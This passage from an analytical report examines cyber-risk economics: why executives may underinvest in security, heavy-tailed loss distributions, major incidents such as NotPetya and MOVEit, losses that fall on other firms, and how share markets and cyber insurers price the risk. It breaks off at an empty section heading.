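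A run of near misses can suggest that each intrusion is less likely to turn serious, but also that intrusions are more frequent than expected. Suppose a company expects one intrusion a year and thinks it equally likely that 1% or 10% of intrusions turn serious. Its chance of a serious incident is then about 5.5% a year. If it has ten intrusions in the next year and none turns serious, the probability that the 1% figure is right rises from 50% to about 72%. But if the company now expects ten intrusions every year, its chance of at least one serious incident in the following year is about 25%. A manager who notices only that nothing bad happened will think the risk has fallen.

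### What executives stand to lose

An executive who judges the risk correctly may still have little personal reason to act on it. Security spending reduces this year's profit, while the losses it prevents don't appear in the accounts. Some security chiefs try to make the benefit visible. One government security chief told Moore et al. about a colleague who graded each division on 20 measures, such as how fast it installed patches, and presented the grades at executives' meetings. The divisions started competing for better grades.

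Following rules and common practice gives executives some protection from blame. Several of the security chiefs said that citing a compliance obligation was the most reliable way to get money for a project, though one warned that "good compliance does not equal good security". When Moore and colleagues asked how organisations set priorities, "industry best practices" came first and "what peers are doing" came last. The two overlap, since best practices are often a written version of what respected peers do. An executive who has followed them can say after a breach that the company did what others would have done.

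Boards also seem to give compliance a lot of weight. Hinton reports that PwC asked 720 chief executives and board members which measures best show that a cyber strategy is reducing risk. Half put a single option combining compliance audits and control effectiveness in their top five, and no other measure was chosen more often. Some of them may have cared more about whether the defences worked than about passing an audit.

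An executive's financial incentive to prevent a breach depends on how much it would cost them personally. Suppose the chief executive of the company in the earlier example gets a yearly bonus of 2% of profit. The $60,000 measure that halves the 0.1% yearly chance of a $200 million incident would then reduce the bonus by $1,200 each year. On average, the executive gains from the measure only if the incident would cost them more than $2.4 million in lost pay and future work. Below that amount, they do better by rejecting the measure, although the company would gain from it.

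Researchers disagree about whether chief executives lose their jobs after breaches. Banker and Feng (2019), writing for the LSE Business Review, studied 348 large firms and found that breaches caused by system deficiencies, such as unpatched software, made firms more likely to force out the head of IT. Chief executives were also more likely to leave after these breaches and after breaches caused by human error, but finance chiefs weren't. Bianchi and Tosun, of Warwick Business School, studied breaches at 41 listed American companies between 2004 and 2016 and found that chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs, but were more likely to get a pay rise several years later. Bianchi and Tosun's sample is much smaller and combines many kinds of breach, including stolen hardware, which could hide an effect on executives whom the board holds responsible.

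Boards also change how they pay executives after cyberattacks. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Stulz's summary of a study of attacks between 2005 and 2014, reports that attacked firms reduced the bonus share of the chief executive's pay and gave more restricted stock and fewer options. Options gain from a rise in the share price but can't fall below zero, so they encourage risk-taking more than stock does. Boards apparently wanted their chief executives to take fewer risks. UCCS's *How repeat data breaches inform executive compensation*, a university summary of research on 1,484 executive records, reports that other executives tend to get more incentive pay after repeated breaches, partly to encourage them to strengthen security.

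These reactions may also show whether leaders had misjudged the risk. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, by Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, presents a model in which a fully informed firm with enough money has no reason to change its policies after an attack, because it has learned nothing new. The attacked firms did change their policies, and their boards were more likely to increase their oversight of risk. This is some of the better evidence that boards had underestimated either the chance of an attack or its cost. But Stulz acknowledges that boards may instead overreact to a rare event, and Banker and Feng warn that dismissing an executive can be symbolic.

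Penalties for executives after a breach vary a lot. *Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Just Lost Her Bonus* (Farber, 2017) reports that Mayer lost her bonus and stock award for the year after an investigation found that senior executives had "mishandled" breaches in 2013 and 2014. The investigation faulted how the executives responded, rather than whether they had spent too little beforehand. After a breach in 2025, the airline Qantas cut its top executives' short-term bonuses by 15%. This cost the chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, A$250,000, but her total pay rose from A$4.4 million to A$6.3 million, according to SecureWorld's *Qantas CEO's Bonus Docked After Cyber Breach* (2025). A penalty of that size is a small fraction of the $2.4 million in the example, though this comparison leaves out any harm to her reputation.

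### The case for spending less

Leaders who refuse a security request may have a better use for the money. A hospital that buys another monitoring system can't spend that money on nurses. In Kamiya and colleagues' model, as in Gordon and Loeb's, a firm that spends the optimal amount on security still faces some cyber risk.

Security staff also have reasons to overstate the need for spending. A bigger budget gives them more people and less chance of being blamed for a breach, while other departments go without. Slightly more than half of the participants in Moore and colleagues' study thought their own organisation spent too little, and 64% thought their peers did. Heads of marketing might well give similar answers about marketing. Another 29% said their peers were spending on the wrong things, an answer the question didn't offer. If they are right, some companies could improve their security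 without a larger budget.

Some apparent reluctance to spend on security comes from a shortage of staff. Moore told My TechDecisions that some managers hesitated to fund projects fully because they feared the security chief lacked the staff to carry them out, while others wanted to spend faster than the security chief could hire. In either case, more money would have bought little extra protection that year.

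Executives can also have a personal reason to spend too much on security because, unlike investors with many small stakes, they usually have only one job to lose. If a breach would cost the executive in the example more than $2.4 million, the executive might buy measures that cost the company more than they save.

In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report from an insurers' association, Pain and Romanosky (2026) say that many firms underinvest, even though Romanosky's earlier work found that typical losses are modest. Both claims can be true if a few losses are very large or if much of the harm falls on people outside the firm.

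## Loss records: how rare and how large catastrophic incidents are

Most recorded cyber incidents cost the victim little compared with its revenue. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) describes Sasha Romanosky's study of 12,000 incidents in a database that Advisen had compiled for insurers. He found that a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year, and that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. He counted expenses such as investigating the breach, notifying customers and dealing with lawsuits. For comparison, he cited an estimate that companies lose 5% of revenue to fraud.

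Romanosky concluded that companies "lack a strong incentive" to spend more, and that they may already be doing the right thing. If a breach costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $20,000, a tenth of the security budget. We can't conclude from this that companies spend too much, because the chance of a breach might be much higher without that budget.

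Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, accepted that the cost to the company is low, but argued that other people often bear substantial costs that company loss figures leave out. He considered this a market failure that governments should address.

Romanosky's conclusion also depends on the typical incident being a good guide to the average one. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also used Advisen's data and found losses so heavy-tailed that the distribution has an infinite mean. Although every real loss is finite, the average of the recorded losses never stabilises, because every so often a new incident is large enough to raise it a lot.

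### Two readings of the breach records

Early studies of the tail measured breaches by the number of people whose data they exposed, because costs were mostly secret. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 breaches between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States. They found that large breaches follow a power law, in which the probability that a breach exposes at least *V* identities is:

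*(u/V)<sup>b</sup>*

Here *u*, the size at which the pattern begins, is about 70,000 identities, and *b*, the tail index, is about 0.7. Above this size, a breach ten times as large is therefore always about a fifth as likely. Maillart and Sornette compared the formula with a more flexible curve, which fitted no better above 70,000 identities. The pattern was the same for businesses, universities, governments and medical institutions.

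When *b* is below 1, the mean is infinite and the few largest breaches account for most of the total. A longer period gives more chances for a giant breach, so the total grows faster than the number of years. Doubling the period multiplies the typical total by roughly 2.7 even if breaches become no more frequent, and people could easily mistake this growth for increasing danger.

Maillart and Sornette also found that the largest losses grow faster than the organisation. An organisation with ten times as many employees has worst-case breaches about 20 times as large. They inferred that, once attackers are inside, taking many records is not much harder than taking a few. If so, an organisation can reduce its worst case by holding less data or keeping it in separate systems.

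Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, disputed both Maillart and Sornette's power law and the common belief that breaches were getting worse. They fitted more than 20 distributions to the full range of sizes of 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015. Only the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, passed their test. It also has a heavy tail, but its mean is finite and very large events become rare faster than under a power law. They argued that Maillart and Sornette found a power law because they had examined only the tail, where the data can't distinguish a power law from a log-normal. The log-normal fits less well above a million records, the range that matters most for catastrophes.

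Edwards and colleagues then tested for trends in breaches caused by attackers and in those caused by carelessness, such as a lost laptop. They found that neither kind had changed in size or frequency over the decade. The security company Symantec had reported a 493% rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, but correcting the data for a single breach reduced the rise to 282%. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no trend at all, a rise of 282% appeared in nearly 18% of year-to-year comparisons.

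The two studies' findings on growth conflict less than they appear to, because Maillart and Sornette found explosive growth only until July 2006, followed by a plateau that covers most of the later study's period. Both studies also conclude that a heavy tail can make a stable problem appear to be getting worse.

Converting records into money is harder. Edwards and colleagues considered a flat cost of $201 per record and a formula in which cost grows with the number of records to the power 0.76. A breach of 10 million records costs about $2 billion at the flat rate and about $440 million under the formula. The formula also makes the tail thinner for costs than for records. Combined with Maillart and Sornette's index of 0.7 for records, it gives an index of 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92, for costs. The mean cost is finite only if this index is above 1, and 0.92 is close enough that the uncertainty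 in the original estimate leaves the question open.

### Newer records, in money

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on the successor to Advisen's database, which now holds more than 150,000 incidents from public sources. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, about 23 times the median. One incident in 20 cost more than $32 million.

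Some of this gap arises because the database mixes small shops with multinationals, so it doesn't follow that every company faces the same tail. But the gap is still there among companies of similar size:

| Annual revenue | Median loss | One in 20 losses exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
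| Under $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |

Insurance claims give a much lower typical loss. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among claims with a recorded loss, the median was $83,000, one in ten exceeded $920,000 and one in 40 exceeded $5 million. Verizon chose not to report the average but says it would run to seven figures, which is at least 12 times the median. IBM (2026) puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, 60 times Verizon's median. Both figures could be right, because a few very large losses can raise an average far above the median.

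The two datasets differ most on small companies. The Cyentia Institute found that the worst 5% of losses exceeded the victim's annual revenue. Verizon found that the worst 2.5% of claims from companies with revenue under $25 million started at about 7% of revenue. Public records contain mostly incidents serious enough to reach the news, a court or a regulator, so they probably overstate how severe incidents generally are. Insurance claims include more of the ordinary incidents but leave out uninsured costs.

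Both sources show losses rising. Verizon's median loss grew by 80% between 2019 and 2024, while prices rose by about 23%, and the threshold for the worst 2.5% of losses more than doubled. The Cyentia Institute's median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and its modelled yearly chance of a significant incident at a typical firm rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. Averages can rise even faster, as when the insurer Chubb's average claim from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion doubled in a year to about $4.4 million in 2025, while claims from small firms were stable (Insurance Journal, 2026).

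These increases don't contradict Edwards and colleagues, who counted stolen records before ransomware became common. The Cyentia Institute also found a plateau in the mid-2010s, then renewed growth from about 2019 as ransomware spread. The median ransomware loss in its data rose about 20-fold from 2008, to $3.2 million, while the threshold for the costliest tenth of other intrusions fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. A company that relied on the overall trend could prepare for the wrong kind of incident.

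### What a hundred incidents can't show

Suppose that losses follow a power law with a minimum of $1 million and an index of 1.1. Half of all incidents then cost less than $1.9 million. The mean is *b*/(*b* − 1) times the minimum, or $11 million. The share of expected loss that comes from incidents larger than *V* is:

*(u/V)<sup>b−1</sup>*

For incidents above $1 billion, this share is 1,000 to the power −0.1, or about half. Only about one incident in 2,000 is that large. A record of 100 incidents has about a 5% chance of containing one, and a record needs nearly 1,400 incidents for an even chance. An analyst whose record lacks such an incident will on average calculate a mean loss of $5.5 million, half the true figure, even if the arithmetic is correct.

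A log-normal curve fitted to the Cyentia Institute's median of $603,000 and its one-in-20 threshold of $32 million also has a mean of about $11 million. The two curves give the same average loss but very different pictures of catastrophe:

| Loss above | Power law: frequency | Power law: share of expected loss | Log-normal: frequency | Log-normal: share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 1 in 900 | 26% |
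| $10 billion | 1 in 25,000 | 40% | 1 in 35,000 | 5% |
| $100 billion | 1 in 316,000 | 32% | 1 in 3.1 million | 0.5% |

The log-normal and power-law curves predict similar frequencies for losses up to about $10 billion, so even a long record of such losses would hardly distinguish them. Above $100 billion, the power law predicts ten times as many catastrophes as the log-normal, and they account for nearly a third of the expected loss rather than almost none. Only a planner who accepts the log-normal can mostly ignore such events.

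The power law can't hold for arbitrarily large losses, because it attributes about 16% of expected loss to incidents above $100 trillion, which is around a year's output of the whole world. If losses are capped at $1 trillion per incident, the mean falls from $11 million to $8.5 million, and the share from incidents above $1 billion falls to 35%, which is still a lot for events that most records don't contain. The choice of cap matters much less here than in Weitzman's climate argument, because raising it tenfold adds only about $500,000 to the mean.

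The owners of a company worth $1 billion count only about $6 million of the $11 million, because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. So a heavy tail can lead a company to underestimate its expected loss, but much of the extra loss would not fall on its owners, who would have no reason to count that part even if they knew about it.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that policymakers might do better to focus on the small breaches that are almost certain to happen than on the rare giant ones. That makes sense if small breaches are easier to prevent. Their frequency alone is a poor argument, because total losses from frequent incidents can be smaller than the loss from one rare catastrophe.

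### The largest incidents

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined the 103 largest incidents from 2015 to 2019. Together they cost $18 billion, with a median of $47 million, and five exceeded $1 billion. NotPetya accounted for roughly $3.5 billion, nearly a fifth of the total. This is about a third of the usual estimate of its damage, probably because many victims never published a figure.

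Johansmeyer counts an event as a catastrophe if it has many victims and costs at least $800 million. By that definition the theft of data from Equifax, an American credit bureau, is a very expensive attack but not a catastrophe. These are the estimated total losses for NotPetya and for the four catastrophes he counted between May 2023 and mid-2024:

| Incident | Cause | Estimated total loss | Higher estimate | Source |
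|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Destructive software spread through a tax program | $10 billion | | Forscey and colleagues |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Attack through a file-transfer program | $1 billion | Over $9 billion | Johansmeyer |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Attack on a processor of medical payments | About $2 billion | | Johansmeyer |
| CDK, 2024 | Attack on a software supplier to US car dealers | About $2 billion | | Johansmeyer |
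| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update to security software | $1.7 billion | $5.4 billion | Johansmeyer |

The estimates are rough. Johansmeyer's figures for the four recent events add up to about $6.7 billion, but his article gives the total as $5.7 billion in some places and $8–10 billion in another. Using the higher estimates for MOVEit and CrowdStrike would raise the total to more than $18 billion.

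He rejects the higher figure for MOVEit because it multiplies the number of stolen records by a standard cost. For the reinsurer Wilton Re, that method gives a loss of about $200 million, or nearly 80% of its life and health premiums for 2023, but the company announced no such loss. This is a good argument against the method. His own figure comes from private conversations with insurance executives, who know what their clients lost but have less reason to know what happened to the people whose data the attackers stole. His case against the higher CrowdStrike estimate is weaker. He objects partly that it would make the event costlier than WannaCry, but he is assuming that the event wasn't costlier.

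Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes have become smaller but seemingly more frequent. The evidence that they are smaller is fairly strong. Catastrophes from 1998 to 2024 cost a total of $326 billion, adjusted for inflation. The four most recent averaged less than $5 billion each, even on the highest estimates, while the earlier ones averaged about $15 billion.

The evidence on frequency is much weaker. Four events clustered within 16 months, but a list of 24 catastrophes over 30 years that uses the same threshold shows a lower rate in the last decade, with six events, than in the two decades before, with 18. Analysts may also have missed smaller catastrophes in the early years, when fewer people were estimating losses, which would make recent ones look smaller and more frequent by comparison.

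### How much of the loss falls on others

The table does not show how losses divide between the organisation where the trouble began and everyone else, which would be the most useful figure for studying underinvestment. The totals for the four recent events combine the two. In each case, the harm clearly went well beyond one company. For example, CDK's outage affected car dealers across the United States, and a single faulty update disrupted CrowdStrike's customers in many industries.

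Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva measured how losses from NotPetya were divided between the firms it hit directly and their customers. They compared firms whose suppliers were hit with similar firms whose suppliers escaped. They found that customers lost about four dollars in profit for every dollar the directly hit firms lost, and that customers with fewer alternative suppliers suffered more. In the notation used earlier, *H/L* was about 4, so a directly hit firm would count only a fifth of the combined loss when deciding how much to spend on defence.

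Baksy and Caratelli used this ratio in their model of the economy. It is probably too high for ordinary incidents, since a thief who copies a database may not interrupt any deliveries. It is also hard to say who should have prevented the harm, because the firms hit directly were themselves victims of a compromised tax program. Part of their loss was therefore an externality of the program maker's security.

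The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover hit one manufacturer rather than a product that many firms share, so any wider harm would have cascaded through suppliers that depend on the carmaker's orders. The British government's £1.5 billion loan guarantee isn't an estimate of that harm. A guarantee costs taxpayers its full value only if the borrower repays nothing, and a government may offer one to prevent losses that haven't yet happened.

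Insurance data give some idea of how much customers lose when an incident starts at one of their suppliers. Verizon found that attacks and faulty updates involving widely used software made up only 2% of claims, but had a median loss of about $253,000, three times the median for all claims. The worst 2.5% exceeded $100 million. These claims had often reached the policy limit, so the real losses were higher. When an attack or failure hit a hosting or service provider instead, the median loss for its customers was about $141,000 and the worst 2.5% exceeded $12 million. Business interruption accounted for half of the recorded losses across both kinds of incident.

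The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest incidents that harmed more than one organisation. The median incident cost $90 million and affected 31 organisations besides the one at the centre, while the largest affected 800. Most damage spread through firms that held other organisations' data. A common-cause failure in a widely used product could reach far more organisations than any of these incidents did.

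### How often a $100 billion event might happen

Too few catastrophes are on record for researchers to fit a reliable curve to them alone. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) adds smaller events of the same kind. The researchers used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that had harmed at least two organisations, and found more than 150, connected to over 5,000 claims. They checked 600 claims by hand and found four mistakes.

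Claims don't record the full economic loss, so Henderson and colleagues ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The four recent catastrophes were all in the top ten, including the top three places. A statistical test didn't rule out a power law for the whole set. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely, which implies a power-law index between 0.7 and 0.85, close to what Maillart and Sornette had found for stolen identities.

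They then extended the line beyond the data. An event 100 times as large as the largest of 2020–2024 would cost $100 billion to $250 billion and happen about once in 206 years, which is roughly a 5% chance in any decade. Henderson and colleagues consider such a loss catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other kinds of insurance.

The estimate assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. But Johansmeyer puts the cost of CDK, which ranked only seventh by number of victims, at about twice that of MOVEit. The cost per victim could also rise in a very large event, because the victims would need the same specialists at once. It could fall if most of the additional victims were small firms with little to lose.

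The older record is also hard to reconcile with this estimate. The same line implies that an event costing $10 billion to $25 billion should happen about once in 30 years. But Johansmeyer's list probably contains several since 1998, because the earlier catastrophes on it had an average cost in that range. The early estimates may be too high, in which case catastrophes may not have shrunk as much as he thinks, or five unusually mild years may make the line understate how often large events happen. Real improvements in defence and recovery could also explain the difference, but nobody has shown that they do.

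### Missing incidents and missing years

Many incidents never enter any record. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys in which security professionals estimated that 60% to 89% of incidents go unreported. Small incidents are the most likely to go unrecorded, so the records overstate both the typical loss and the share of incidents that are catastrophic. Underreporting has much less effect on the estimated number of catastrophes per year, because an event with thousands of victims is hard to hide.

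The recorded size of a large loss is more likely to be too low than too high. The Cyentia Institute's figures mostly cover direct costs that victims can easily quantify. Verizon's cover only what a policy insures, plus the deductible, and omit damage to reputation. Neither source includes much of the harm to outsiders. Verizon also excludes claims on which the insurer paid nothing, about 45% of the total, so the median for all claims would be lower than $83,000. Both sources can therefore overstate what a typical incident costs the victim while understating what a catastrophe costs society.

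Changes in reporting can look like changes in risk. By January 2015, 48 American states required organisations to disclose certain breaches, and the Cyentia Institute thinks such laws contributed to the early rise in recorded incidents. Reporting delays can make incidents appear to fall. A lag explains the sharp drop in Cyentia's data for late 2024, since a separate collection of news reports found more than 3,500 incidents in that quarter. Lawsuits can add to the cost of a breach years afterwards, and 60% of the claims from 2025 were still open when Verizon studied them. None of these datasets covers the losses of October 2026.

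Johansmeyer's record covers 27 years, which is too short to estimate reliably how often the largest events happen, and better reporting wouldn't lengthen it. If a $100 billion event happens on average once in 206 years, there is an 88% chance of seeing none in 27 years. If it happens once in 50 years, the chance is still 58%. Seeing none would therefore be only about one and a half times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, even though the expected loss from such events differs fourfold. Technology also changes over 27 years, so the oldest data may reflect a risk that no longer exists.

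## What investors and insurers charge for the risk

Loss records are too short to show how often the largest incidents happen, but investors and insurers still have to price cyber risk, and they lose money if they price it too low. If their prices reflected the full harm of a catastrophe, companies would have a financial reason to help prevent one, even if their own leaders misjudged the danger. The evidence suggests that investors and insurers do price cyber risk, but mostly the risk of incidents that harm one company at a time.

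### Share and option prices

Kamiya and colleagues found that attacked firms' share prices fell significantly when attackers had taken customers' financial information, and hardly moved otherwise. Where prices did fall, shareholders lost much more than the attack directly cost the company. Lost reputation probably explains some of the difference. Some may also be a correction by investors who had underestimated the risk before the attack.

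Investors also seem to want compensation before any attack happens. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca and colleagues, 2023) used the wording of annual filings to estimate how exposed each listed American company was. Shares in highly exposed companies returned up to 8.3% a year more than others on average, but did badly in periods of high cyber risk. The higher average return means that buyers paid less for the same future profits, as they would for shares with any other extra risk. But many exposed companies are in information technology, where shares can do well for reasons unrelated to cyber risk.

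In *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023) counted cybersecurity terms in transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. They used about 348,000 transcripts from 13,000 listed firms between 2002 and 2021, and kept only the terms that helped to predict recorded attacks. Firms whose calls contained more of these terms had lower share returns in the same quarter. This is compatible with the higher average returns that Florackis and colleagues found, because bad news lowers the share price at once, and investors who buy at the lower price can then earn more.

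An option to sell a share at a fixed price works like insurance against a fall, so its cost shows what investors will pay for protection. These options cost more for firms exposed to cyber risk, but the effect is small. Going from no exposure to some raised the measured cost of protection against large falls by 1.6% of a standard deviation. Studies of climate and political risk found effects of roughly similar size, so Jamilov and colleagues infer that cyber risk is among the most important risks firms face. The same results could equally mean that none of the three risks affects option prices much. Cyber risk also affected firms whose own earnings calls showed no exposure but which were in the same country and industry as exposed firms, so investors apparently see the risk as partly shared.

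Jamilov and colleagues estimate that cyber risk costs the world $226 billion a year, excluding indirect effects. A newer version of their paper, forthcoming in the Journal of Finance, covers more than 14,000 firms from 2003 to 2025 and raises the estimate to around $1 trillion, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*. The increase doesn't mean the risk has quadrupled, because the data now cover more firms and more recent years, and both figures are back-of-the-envelope estimates.

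A share price reflects only what the company's owners expect to gain or lose. If investors discount future losses at 5% a year, the hypothetical company's expected loss of $200,000 a year from its rare large incident lowers its value by $4 million. Other people's expected loss from the same incident is $2 million a year, or $40 million in present value, but the share price reflects only the part that courts would make the company pay.

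Some of the $40 million is reflected in the share prices of customers and suppliers, but those firms' shareholders can't make the company patch its software. A fund that owned shares in all of them would have a reason to press for better security. Even that fund would ignore harm to patients and households, because share prices don't reflect it.

The blog post points out that markets price cyber risk, and asks whether recent falls in share prices fit the idea that investors think it is rising. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects listed companies' own losses to multiply soon, but a much weaker one to the externality claim, because companies would still underinvest in defence even if investors priced each company's own losses perfectly.

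### What an insurer has to charge

An insurer charges a premium and promises to pay the policyholder's losses up to a limit. Its loss ratio is the share of premiums spent on claims. If the ratio is 53%, the remaining 47% has to cover salaries, commissions, profit and the cost of being ready for a very bad year. Most insurers also buy reinsurance, which means they give another company part of their premiums and it pays part of their claims.

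Being ready for a bad year is expensive in cyber insurance because of accumulation risk, an insurer's exposure to one event that triggers claims on many policies together. Suppose that an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. Its expected loss is $10 million. If the claims are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and even a 1-in-200 year costs only about $19 million. (EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a year that bad.)

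Now suppose that 300 of the policyholders use the same cloud provider, and that there is also a 1% chance each year of a failure there that costs each of them $1 million. The expected loss rises by only $3 million, but the 1-in-200 loss rises to about $310 million. The insurer needs investors to put up the difference between that and the expected loss. If they want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the insurer has to charge:

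| | Independent claims only | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $13 million |
| 1-in-200 loss | $19 million | $310 million |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $9 million | $297 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.7 million | $23.8 million |
| Average premium before expenses | $10,700 | $36,800 |

The expected loss rises by 30%, but the premium more than triples. If the extra claims had come separately instead of together, the expected loss would still have been $13 million, but the 1-in-200 loss would have been only about $23 million.

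Almost all the added cost comes from the 300 policyholders who share a provider. An insurer that knew who they were could charge each of them about $99,000 and everyone else about $10,000. This would give companies a reason to avoid the most popular provider that they don't get from their share price or their own risk. But the insurer has to know what its policyholders depend on, which is hard to find out for a component like Log4j. If it charges everyone the average instead, the price doesn't discourage companies from sharing a provider.

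Reinsurance can lower the cost. A large reinsurer already holds capital against hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as a cyber catastrophe, so it can use some of the same capital for both. If it needed only a fifth as much extra capital, the average premium in the example would fall to about $17,800. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, reinsurers absorb much of the accumulation risk in cyber insurance but pass on only a limited part of it. The risk therefore ends up with a fairly small group of companies.

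### Falling prices in 2026

Cyber insurance has become cheaper while most other signs of risk have risen. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) describes a fourth consecutive year of falling rates (the price of a given amount of cover). *Swiss Re sees cyber insurance growth opportunity* (Mixides, 2026) reports that rates fell by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, or about 17% in total. Swiss Re still expects total premiums to reach $16.4 billion in 2026. If premiums grow by their usual 5% while rates fall by 5%, insurers are taking on about 10% more risk than a year earlier.

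American insurers' claims have meanwhile risen faster than their premiums. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, summarises figures from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators. The loss ratio rose from 48.7 in 2024 to 53 in 2025, the highest since the ransomware surge during the pandemic. Premium rates fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row.

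Cheaper policies explain part of the rise. If claims had stayed the same, a cut of about 8% in the price of cover would have raised the ratio from 48.7 to 53. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026), from the insurance broker Marsh, reports that American cyber rates fell by only 3% in that quarter. If that is typical of the year, the cost of claims for a given amount of cover probably rose too.

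The ratio for 2025 may still go up. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, found a 30% rise in third-party claims, in which someone else demands compensation from the policyholder. These claims take longer to settle, so insurers don't yet know what they will cost, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

Christopher Graham of AM Best told Reinsurance News that cyber insurance prices rose immediately when losses surged during the pandemic, but are now falling faster as losses rise. Swiss Re and S&P Global Ratings think the fall is slowing, especially in the United States.

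Moody's, another credit rating company, has warned that attackers can now scan networks for weaknesses faster than defenders can patch them. Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, reports this warning and notes that cyber insurance brings in less than 1% of the world's property and casualty premiums. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, said that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, noted that this had not yet affected insurance prices.

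If Dimon's tenfold figure applied to insured claims and nothing else changed, a loss ratio of 53% would become 530%, and insurers would pay out $5.30 for every dollar they collected. Insurers are cutting prices, which they would not do if they expected such losses. They may be wrong, or the tenfold figure may apply better to attempted attacks or the danger to a large bank than to the average claim.

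Most of these prices predate the surge in attacks of October 2026. Most of the 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported dramatic increases in breaches that month, though one said that the number of severe incidents had stayed level (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Marsh's index, which covers all kinds of commercial insurance, fell by 5% in the third quarter, the ninth quarterly fall in a row (Hemenway, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, 2026), but that quarter ended in September. The index for the last quarter of 2025 came out in early February, so the first one to include October 2026 will probably appear in early 2027. Policies also typically run for a year, so even an alarmed insurer can't reprice most of them until renewal.

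### Why prices might fall while the risk rises

Competition is probably the main reason. Swiss Re finds that insurers want to sell more cover than companies want to buy. An insurer that charges enough to cover a rare catastrophe then loses customers to one that doesn't, and in most years the cheaper insurer looks just as well managed. In the example, there is a 76% chance that the shared failure won't happen in 27 years.

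The large attacks of 2025 didn't change this. S&P Global (2025) quotes a market comment that no loss had yet been critical enough to push prices up. It also reports that prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, after ransomware claims had increased, and have fallen in every quarter since the third quarter of 2023. Premiums should include a charge for a 1-in-100-year event every year, including the years without one. If prices rise only after a bad loss, they include little for catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

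Insurers' more favourable explanation is that their policyholders have become safer. S&P Global Ratings credits strict security requirements, faster detection of attacks and more investment by the insured companies. Insurers have also dropped or repriced customers with poor records. Vanessa Leemans of the insurer Axa XL told S&P Global that her company turns down business when the price isn't adequate.

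Claims figures partly support this. According to Hinton's summary, Chubb's largest customers made about 10 claims for every 100 policies in 2025, down from 15 a year earlier. But their average claim doubled, so the yearly cost of claims per policy rose by a third, from about $330,000 to $440,000. For small and midsize companies, the average claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000. Better controls could therefore justify lower prices for smaller companies, but they do little to explain lower prices for the largest.

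Results also vary widely between insurers. In 2025, Berkshire Hathaway's loss ratio was 88% and Beazley's was 16%. Some of this gap is luck, but it also suggests that insurers still differ a great deal in how well they choose customers and price policies.

S&P Global Ratings finds that the business is still broadly profitable, but a loss ratio of 53 in a year without a catastrophe doesn't show whether the premiums would also cover one. In the example, $10 million of claims in an ordinary year and a loss ratio of 53 would mean premiums of $18.9 million. If expenses took 30% of premiums, about $3.2 million would be left after claims. That would barely cover the $3 million of expected losses from the shared failure, leaving almost nothing for the $23.8 million cost of capital. The insurer would be charging far too little, even though it would report a profit in most years.

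Real insurers may not be in that position, because they have reinsurance and may be less exposed to a single failure. However, S&P Global Ratings reports that competition has led insurers to cover more of the income a company loses when a supplier suffers a cyber incident. This makes a policy more useful to each buyer, but it also adds to insurers' exposure, because one supplier's failure can produce more claims at once. The change is the best evidence in these reports that competition is lowering the price of accumulation risk in particular. S&P Global Ratings still considers gradual price rises more likely than a period of losses followed by a sharp correction.

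### What the policies leave out

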